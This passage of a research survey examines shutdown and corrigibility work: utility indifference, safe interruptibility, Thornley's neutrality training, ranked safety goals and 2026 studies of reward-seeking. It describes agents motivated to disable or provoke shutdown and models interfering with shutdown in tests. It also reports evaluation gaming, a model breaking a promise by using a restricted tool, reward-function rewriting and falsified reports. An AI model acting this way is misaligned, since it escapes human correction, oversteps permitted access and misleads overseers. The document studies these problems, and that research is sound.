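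It is fair to describe RLHF as industrialized reward learning, but not as industrialized CIRL. Learning goals from people is now standard, but the standard method does not include CIRL's lasting uncertainty about those goals, or the asking and waiting that follow from it.

### Russell's group in 2026

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley still works on the assistance game itself. Shallow Review's 2025 entry on the subject, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists five papers, of which Russell co-wrote two and Dragan co-wrote three. Russell's recent co-written work has concentrated on larger games, players who see only part of the situation, and algorithms with guarantees.

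In July 2026 Russell and four Berkeley colleagues published the first efficient algorithms that provably learn to play repeated assistance games, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026). In these games, a human and an assistant interact over many rounds. In each round the human has a preference, which can change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both learn the reward. They have no common language at first, so each action has to both earn reward and serve as a signal.

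The players can't try every combination of strategies, because even ten possible preferences and five actions per player give 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about computational complexity is false. To halve the average shortfall from the 63% mark, the players need about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if they agree on a code in advance.

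The guarantee still requires the human to follow an algorithm too, working out in each round what an ideal coordinator would do and playing the human's part of that plan. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods, but it has to see the true reward after every round, which the robot in the original game never does. The preferences also can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so the theorem does not cover an assistant that changes what people want.

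## Utility indifference and the shutdown problem

In an assistance game, a robot accepts shutdown because the human's decision gives it information about the goal. Utility indifference is meant to make an agent indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed, even if the agent is certain of its goal and the goal is wrong.

### Why an agent would interfere with its off switch

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the task, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine the two so that the agent:

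- shuts down when people press the button
- has no reason to prevent them from pressing it
- has no reason to make them press it
- builds other agents only if those agents obey the button too
- otherwise does its task.

The obvious way to combine the task function and the shutdown function is to score the agent by the first if nobody presses the shutdown button and by the second if somebody does. Suppose the task scores 10, shutdown scores 1, and the agent expects people to press the button with probability 0.4. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If it can disable the button by giving up 2 points, its expected score is 10 − 2 = 8, so it disables the button.

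Making shutdown more valuable creates the opposite problem. If shutdown is worth 20, then leaving the button alone is worth 14 and making sure somebody presses it is worth 20. An agent that can't reach the button might then deliberately cause harm to scare people into pressing it.

Assigning a value of 10 to both shutdown and continued operation removes the agent's incentives to prevent or cause shutdown, but only while the task stays worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can now do far more of its task, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown. If its prospects worsen, it has a reason to cause shutdown.

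Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. They objected that the agent would still have an incentive to find ways of influencing people that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted an agent without that incentive, and compared adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

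### Armstrong's correction

In 2010 Armstrong imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. An AI that planned to turn against people would first take control of the detonator. But if it were indifferent to the explosion, taking the detonator would only complicate its plan, so it would most likely leave the detonator with the person. To make the AI indifferent, its designers need to be able to change its utility function, but they don't have to understand it.

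Armstrong's method makes the AI indifferent to the result of some chance event, which the designers then connect to the explosives. He compares worlds with the same history up to that event. If U₁ is the average utility of the worlds in which the event triggers the explosives, and U₀ is the average for the others, every world ω in the first group gets the new utility

v(ω) = u(ω) − U₁ + U₀.

The two groups now have the same average, and Armstrong proved that until the event happens, the AI's decisions don't depend on how likely the explosion is. He recommended a quantum measurement as the event, so that its probability would stay constant. If the AI could work out in advance that one result was impossible, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

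Soares and colleagues applied a version of this to the shutdown button. When people press it, the agent receives the shutdown utility plus a correction:

f = E[task utility | not pressed] − E[shutdown utility | pressed].

Both averages depend on what the agent has already done. If the task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, the correction is 9. The correction changes when the agent's prospects change.

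| Situation | Task, if nobody presses | Shutdown | Correction | Total, if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| After a windfall | 50 | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| After a setback | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Disabling the button would now reduce the agent's utility from 10 to 8, so it leaves the button alone. It also shuts down when people press the button, because by then the correction is fixed and the agent can increase its utility only by shutting down properly.

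### Why its authors found it insufficient

Before anyone presses the button, the corrected agent acts exactly like one that pursues the task and is certain that nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues also proved this, and this behavior leads to most of the method's failures.

One of their examples is an agent that writes software for heavy construction machines. Suppose that, if nobody presses the shutdown button, the project is worth 10 with machines that would obey it and 10.1 if the agent saves time by leaving that feature out. If somebody does press it, the outcome is worth 1 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they keep running, which is a disaster. The correction adds 9 to the first outcome, so an agent with obedient machines gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. It adds 1,010.1 to the second, so an agent with disobedient machines gets 10.1 either way. The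 agent therefore leaves the feature out, because the correction cancels the loss from the disaster.

For the same reason, the agent won't sacrifice any performance on its task to keep the button working or to make its successors obey the button. It also has no reason to check that it has received the right instruction.

In another failure, the agent's task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the task would be worth 10 given no press, and the correction would raise the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm cannot affect how the coin lands. The agent would also have a reason to change people who tended to press the button after something it considered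 very good news.

Soares and colleagues thought the coin-toss failure might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause rather than what an unpressed button would reveal. The construction-machine failure worried them more, because it comes from compensating the agent for lost utility, which is how the method works. An agent can't behave exactly like one that ignores the button and also spend effort on keeping the button working. They knew of no principled way to decide how much effort it should spend.

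It was also unclear what shutting down should mean. An agent constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every machine at once, but taking the building down safely could require it to stay on for days. "Corrigibility" concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. The paper studied the shutdown button only as a small model of correction in general, not as a device it expected anyone to install.

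Armstrong expected an AI that rewrites itself to keep the correction in most circumstances, but he warned that it might, for example, raise the value of turning against people in situations the correction didn't cover. By 2015 he had a version that avoided the failure with the construction machines. According to Soares and colleagues, that version still made agents act on false beliefs and therefore take bad gambles.

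### Interrupting an agent while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied a related problem in reinforcement learning. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore brings an average reward of only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying in boxes is more important.

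In the paper, which newspapers described as being about Google's "big red button", Orseau and Armstrong assumed that people could stop a robot and wanted one that would not learn to avoid or seek being stopped. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior, during which it follows a separate policy such as "go inside". They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite any number of interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

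Some ordinary learning algorithms already do this. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value by the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the reward just received and α controls how quickly the agent learns. The maximum is over the actions available in the next state, s′. If a person forces the robot to go inside, Q-learning still values being outside by the best thing the robot could have done there, which is to carry a box.

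The algorithm Sarsa updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the highest value among the available actions. If an interruption forces the agent to return inside, the low value of that action lowers the estimated value of going outside. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, an agent could earn a discounted total of 2 if nobody interrupted it, but an agent that expects frequent interruptions settles for 1.8 in a place where they never happen. Sarsa can be fixed by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the update, regardless of what the interruption makes the agent do.

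Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

The guarantee has conditions that would be awkward in practice. The agent has to keep exploring, so during training it must sometimes ignore the button, though ever more rarely. The proof also assumes that the interruption is part of the agent. If somebody cuts the power instead, the agent may treat this as an ordinary event in its environment and learn to avoid it. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also won't prepare for a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled shutdowns might need a completely different solution.

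"Safely Interruptible Agents" left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. Developers usually train language models with methods of this kind, so the paper's result for Q-learning doesn't automatically extend to language models.

### Later indifference methods

In *"Indifference" methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke separated three aims that earlier work had not distinguished. Designers may want a reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability. They may want "effective disbelief", where the agent behaves as if the event could never happen. Or they may want to replace one reward function with another and have the agent act, until the change, as if it didn't expect it.

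Armstrong and O'Rourke gave methods for each aim, some of which work even if nobody fully understands the agent's reward. Effective disbelief still has an obvious drawback, because a delivery robot that acts as if it won't be shut down might set out with urgent medicine minutes before people switch it off.

Koen Holtman, whose work the 2023 shallow review called neglected, addressed the failure that had worried Soares and colleagues most. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he added a safety layer to a utility maximizer to cancel its incentive to resist changes to its goals. He proved that the layer works in a large class of worlds without hostile forces, even for agents that can reason about rewriting themselves. Unlike the agent in the construction example, these agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, though a strong enough attacker could still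 break it.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that finds the best plan for an imagined world and then carries it out in the real one. If shutdown doesn't affect the agent's goal in the imagined world, the plan gives the agent no reason to guard the shutdown button. Like Armstrong's correction, this design needs a utility function and a model of the world that designers can edit. A language model has no separate component of either kind that developers could edit directly.

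### Thornley's theorems

Interest in the shutdown problem grew again in the 2020s. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the difficulty of keeping an agent corrigible as it becomes more capable, along with six research agendas that address it. One of the most developed is by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who treats shutdown as an engineering puzzle for decision theorists.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about a wider class of agents than Soares and colleagues considered. The first concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. The choice affects only the probability of a press. Under conditions that look modest, the agent tries to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers shutdown. One of these conditions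 is that the agent has no aversion to tampering itself.

An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed might not try to control it. But Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third shows that patient agents will give up utility in advance to control the button. Suppose preventing a press would gain an agent 10 units of utility 100 steps from now. That gain is worth almost nothing now at a discount factor of 0.9, but about 3.7 units at 0.99. Patience makes an agent better at long tasks, but also willing to give up more to avoid shutdown.

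Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for a solution, since any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate one of their conditions. He eventually dropped completeness, which requires an agent comparing two options either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. For example, someone torn between careers in law and music may stay torn after the law firm offers another hundred dollars. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If the person had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer law.

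Armstrong's method makes the agent exactly indifferent, so the correction must change whenever the value of either outcome does. A preferential gap can persist through such changes without any correction.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much from the first theorem about an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind defying them. It would then no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, so the theorem would not apply.

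Thorstad is right that the theorem needs further assumptions before it can support a forecast of catastrophe. But his reply assumes the agent cares enough about people's wishes, and designers want a shutdown mechanism partly in case it doesn't. Thornley's work therefore seems stronger as a study of what a failsafe requires than as evidence that AI will resist shutdown.

Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations they did not encounter in training. They showed that if a reward function favors shutdown, swapping two of its values can produce one that favors staying on, provided the agent is patient enough and can keep returning to some other state. If training leaves all such reward functions equally likely, and there are many states to return to, the agent is unlikely to accept shutdown. Thorstad objects that training carries over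 to new cases, so an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Such an agent can prefer a productive hour to a wasted hour, but it has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, whatever it would achieve in each.

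Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent ignore how its actions change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. The agent compares options by adding up its scores for each possible length. Suppose it would score 10 if people shut it down early and 20 if they shut it down late, and the two are equally likely. It could persuade its overseer to wait, which would raise the probability of a late shutdown to 0.9 but lower its score by 1 in either case. The agent would not do this, because its total would fall from 30 to 28.

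| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Persuade the overseer | 9 | 19 | 18 | 28 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score persuades the overseer, while a neutral agent, which uses the last column, doesn't. The neutral agent still gives weight to the score it would get if it were shut down early, so it has a reason to get something useful done before then. A utility-indifferent agent lacks that reason because it plans as if nobody will press the button.

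To train this behavior, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length. They tested it on simple agents that learned to collect coins in one small grid. The agent runs through the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward for a coin of value c is

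λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in this one, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is less than 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m means a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one.

With two lengths and a λ of 0.9, a perfect first run earns 1. A perfect second run earns about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember what it chose. Its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can.

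In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In each grid the agent could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The networks scored about 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality. An agent choosing between two lengths would get that score by picking one of them about 79% of the time. The networks also collected about three-quarters of the coins available for the lengths they chose, 11% or 18% more than ordinary agents, depending on the algorithm. Ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the neutral agents from overfitting to those grids.

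A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* trained two language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. The models then answered 500 questions about new kinds of tasks. Another 500 questions gave them a choice they had not been trained on, which was whether to give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
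|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer trajectory | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The last two rows are the most encouraging, because theory predicts that agents trained only for POST will also stop giving up score to influence shutdown. But the models still gave the answer that did so a probability of 23% or 30%. After training, Llama was also reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid the subject of shutdown rather than to ignore its probability. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the rate of influencing a human overseer fell only from 91% to 47%.

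These models chose from a list of answers, and the researchers read off the probability of each one. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent with real access to a computer would leave its shutdown mechanism alone. Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents in more realistic environments.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents perform worse. If an agent can press a button to extend its run and collect far more coins, a neutral agent will press it only half the time, however valuable the extra coins are. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues agree that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that ordinary sense too, but he and his colleagues have yet to test this.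 The loss should matter less where people decide how long a task runs, since a neutral agent has no reason to resist either an extension or a shutdown.

A neutral agent also has no strong reason to avoid interfering with shutdown when interference has no downside. The trained Qwen model was close to indifferent in such cases. The proposal therefore depends on resistance usually having some downside for the agent, such as the effort of hiding it.

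Successors are a problem here too. In reply to a question, Thornley conceded that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. He expects most new agents to be copies, which would inherit the original's neutrality, while training a different kind would give the agent an alignment problem of its own. He adds that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide that it was creating shutdown-resisting agents, so people would probably notice. These are plausible reasons for optimism, but they don't prove that the agent will build obedient successors.

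If developers can't train neutrality more reliably than good values, it won't help when the training of values fails. Thornley thinks they can, because the length of a trajectory is easy to observe and the rule is simple. Cullen and colleagues intend to compare neutrality with alternatives.

### Making shutdown or correction the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, take the opposite approach and give the agent the goal of being shut down. People keep control of the button, and the agent does useful work to persuade them to press it. If the agent escapes their control, it should switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had worried that such an agent would manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is less serious than it appears, but because of it people must never let harmful behavior become the agent's quickest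 way to get shut down.

In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would try above all to keep its principal, a particular person or group, able to notice and correct its mistakes. It would have a reason to repair a broken shutdown button and to make its successors obey, because both help the principal stay in control. Harms also hopes that an agent that is only roughly corrigible would help people find and fix its flaws.

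This gives up the separate task utility that Armstrong's method had to balance. But the agent is then only as good as its principal, since it has no values of its own that would lead it to refuse a terrible order. Training might also produce an agent that wants its principal's approval, and it could behave much the same as a corrigible one until deceiving the principal became easier than helping. Harms offered a mathematical definition of corrigibility only as a rough stand-in, so the proposal has no guarantee comparable to those of the indifference theorems.

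Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept several goals but ranked them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has five separate utility functions, in this order:

1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding large impacts, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation
5. doing the task, for a limited reward.

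The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. The agent in the construction example would therefore never give up the off switch to finish its project slightly faster. Nayebi proves that the agent defers in the off-switch game even when neither the human nor the agent sees everything, and extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. If the agent learns each utility function with a small error, the probability that it violates a safety goal still has an upper bound.

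Someone still has to train an accurate measure of deference or truthfulness, and a capable agent would search for cases where the measure is wrong. Ranking these goals first makes errors in the measure matter more, because no lower-ranked goal can outweigh them. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, but he shows that people can check this for a limited period.

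### What developers tell their models about shutdown

Anthropic and OpenAI deal with shutdown mainly through written norms and training, as they do with side effects. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down its AI systems. Claude may object or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. It also should not help other AIs evade oversight. This last rule addresses part of the problem of successors, which the correction term did not cover.

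For the current period of AI development, Anthropic gives this norm priority over Claude's broader ethical judgment because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing, perhaps including Claude. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to keep the commitment even if an argument against it seems convincing. Soares and colleagues started from the same concern, that an agent might have the wrong goal.

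In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to adopt goals, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or gathering resources, beyond those that follow from their instructions and the document itself. This resembles Thornley's aim of removing a preference about when shutdown happens. But a model's assigned task could still give it a reason to stay on, which is the case the formal work was designed for.

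Neither company's norm uses a utility correction to make shutdown and continued operation equally valuable. Anthropic's is closer to Nayebi's ranking because it puts accepting human correction before most other considerations, though the constitution contains no numerical weights. Developers can also explain in ordinary language what a safe stop involves, for example that a model halfway through moving a company's files shouldn't leave them scattered. Soares and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory definition of a safe stop for their agent.

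No theorem supports the norms, and some leading models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad considers these tests weak evidence about catastrophes, because none of their tasks could cause one and most models complied once they had clear instructions. He concludes that people should state shutdown requests clearly and give reasons for them. That should help when a model misunderstands the request or gives too much weight to finishing its task, but it would help much less when a model understands the request and has its own goal to protect.

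## Why the work moved elsewhere: the five cases compared

Four explanations could account for the way work on these proposals shrank or changed direction:

- Advanced AI came from language models instead of the reward-maximizing agents that the theory described.
- Critics raised theoretical objections that nobody answered.
- Each proposal depended on a few people, who changed topic.
- Cheaper methods did enough of the job.

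All four could be partly true, but they predict different things about which proposals declined and when.

### Which declines came first

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-3 made many researchers take language models seriously as a route to general AI. The table compares these dates with the work of the people who originated or did most to develop each proposal.

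| Proposal | Their last major paper on it | When they turned away | Compared with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 2017 (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | Soares and colleagues found it insufficient in 2015 | Before GPT-3 |
| Quantilization | 2015 (Taylor) | Uncertain; Carey ran the 2019 tests | Before GPT-3 |
| Impact regularization | 2020 (Krakovna and colleagues) | By 2022, if the comment on stopping was Krakovna's | Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
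| AUP | 2020 (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli) | 2022 | Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
| Assistance games | 2026 (Russell and colleagues) | They have not | No decline |

Judging by their publications, the people who proposed utility indifference and quantilization had mostly turned to other work before language models looked important. Koen Holtman, who joined the work later, kept developing related designs for shutdown until 2021.

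The move away from the two impact measures is harder to date. Their last major papers came out in the same year as GPT-3, but some of the doubts were older. Habryka already expected little from impact measures in 2019. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Turner told AXRP that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from an advanced AI. He drew on his power-seeking theorems, not on anything about language models, and pointed out that such an agent considers all the outcomes it could bring about and picks whichever one ranks highest under its rule.

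### Language models and unanswered objections

If language models ended this work, the steepest declines should have come after 2020, in the proposals that are hardest to apply to a language model. AUP fits this pattern best. Turner himself gave this explanation, but only in October 2024, and his 2022 account gave other reasons. Utility indifference fits badly. It is hard to apply to a language model, which has no separate utility function to correct, but interest in the method had faded years before this mattered.

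Language models had the opposite effect on quantilization, giving its central idea a new use. Quantilization needs a trusted distribution, and it had been unclear where that would come from. A pretrained language model is a ready-made distribution over things people might write. The papers by Kwa, Laidlaw, Cohen and their colleagues on staying close to such a model all date from 2024. For impact measures, language models better explain why few people returned to the work than why the inventors left.

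If unanswered objections ended the work, each proposal should have declined soon after a serious objection, and proposals with equally serious problems should have fared about equally. Utility indifference fits the first prediction. Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent designed this way would give up nothing to keep its shutdown button working, and most of the researchers who took up the shutdown problem in the 2020s used other methods. AUP fits that prediction only loosely. Turner had no solution to Armstrong's subagent loophole, but he didn't name it as his reason for leaving.

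Unanswered objections did not end work on assistance games. Carey's objection about faulty reward models and MIRI's about robots with nothing left to learn both concern the central claim about shutdown, and neither has a complete answer. The work continued partly because its questions shifted to larger games and to players who see only part of the situation. An unanswered objection ended a line of work only when the researchers had no related problem they preferred to solve.

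### People and substitutes

All five cases fit the expectation that work on a proposal that depends on a few people will stop when they leave, unless an institution can replace them. Relative reachability depended on Krakovna's group, AUP on Turner, quantilization on Taylor, and indifference on Armstrong and a few people at MIRI. Assistance games had a research center at Berkeley, where new researchers could join established ones.

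Departures only partly explain why a line of work ends, since they leave open why the researchers left and why nobody replaced them. The center at Berkeley may also have kept its researchers because assistance games kept producing publishable results, in which case the proposal's success helped sustain the center.

If easier substitutes had caused the declines, they would have appeared first, and people would not have returned to the original problems. OpenAI's written norms on side effects date from 2025, five years after the last major papers on impact measures, so they came too late to explain that decline. People did return to the shutdown problem, and more of them worked on it in 2025 than in 2023, although developers already had norms about it. Substitutes mainly explain why developers never needed to adopt the formulas.

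It is also uncertain whether the substitutes do enough. In a December 2026 test, the startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in an evaluation to score well without completing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, had one of 4.1%. The rates were far higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google DeepMind (62.8%) and Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI (50.9%). Current methods can produce low rates, but some well-funded developers have not achieved them.

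### Reward as a training signal

In 2022 Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimizes for. If he was right, much of the theory behind these proposals doesn't apply to trained neural networks, even if the other objections can be answered.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network after it has acted, making it more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward, though textbooks describe this as learning to maximize reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and carrying it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, because the earlier presses didn't strengthen button-seeking. A robot that has come to care about clearing away trash even has a reason to leave the button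 alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button and clear away less trash.

Turner also considered the reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He said it selects equally for agents that seek anything that always accompanies the reward. If a goal square is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but that is not most people's overriding aim.

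Theorems that show a learning algorithm will find the reward-maximizing policy don't settle the matter either, because they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly. If people did, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently pleasurable drug found there.

An impact penalty has the same limitation. A robot might be trained in rooms where every vase stands on a rug, with a penalty that lowers its reward whenever it breaks a vase. If its network learns to keep off rugs, the robot earns the highest possible penalized reward in training, then breaks a vase that stands on a bare floor. The theory of impact measures assumed that the agent would recalculate the penalty in the new room. Most of the AUP agents in the first gridworlds did this, because they planned ahead with a model. The SafeLife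 agents were networks trained with the penalty, so Turner's argument applies to them.

He concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize. Impact regularization, AUP and utility indifference were all attempts to find one. Quantilization is less vulnerable to this criticism because it limits how often an agent takes an action relative to the base distribution, whatever goals the network has learned. Developers who use best-of-n sampling impose this limit from outside the network.

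### Replies to Turner

Turner was writing about algorithms that adjust a network's behavior directly, without planning. He accepted that AIXI, which calculates expected reward by definition, would maximize it. Richard Ngo, who had reached a similar view earlier, thought Turner had stated the point far too strongly and overestimated how many researchers were making the mistake. Other critics distinguished the training algorithm, which does search for behavior that earns high reward, from the resulting network, which may have some other aim.

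A harsher critic thought the argument covered only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. The critic held that language models do optimize reward, and cited their cheating on tests as proof. Turner answered that a model that copies the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to complete the task. His argument was about an agent that values the reward signal itself and would rather have it than a completed task. He pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude, step by step, toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

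The distinction is sound and helps defend Turner's claim, but it does less to protect people, because a model that cheats on its tests delivers broken software whether or not it values reward for its own sake.

Turner also conceded that he had been wrong to assume that an agent would form its values before it knew what reward was, as children do. Language models read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a model that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to finishing the task and tries to influence that signal.

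### The evidence from 2026

Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022, especially to train models that reason at length and agents that write software. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes a model aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model with that aim behaves the same as one that aims to help as long as the grader rewards helpful answers, so the researchers changed what models believed the grader rewarded.

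The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader prefers, the model is responding to the grader's preferences and not just to new information about code. The researchers avoided stating these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

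The method was applied to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

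| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Most of the difference therefore comes from the other copy, which became honest when it believed that honesty scored well. This suggests the later model already acted as if graders rewarded finishing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a similar result in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

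The method also gave sensible results when the researchers knew roughly what to expect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. That version shifted toward the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training.

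The o3 result comes from a single training run, so it may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3. It compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and did not find the effect. This suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong.

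### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread traits that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is as

change = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward,

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the trait and high reward go together. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and these pass their tests 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one round. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this kind closely matched the changes in language models they trained.

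*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its co-authors also include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

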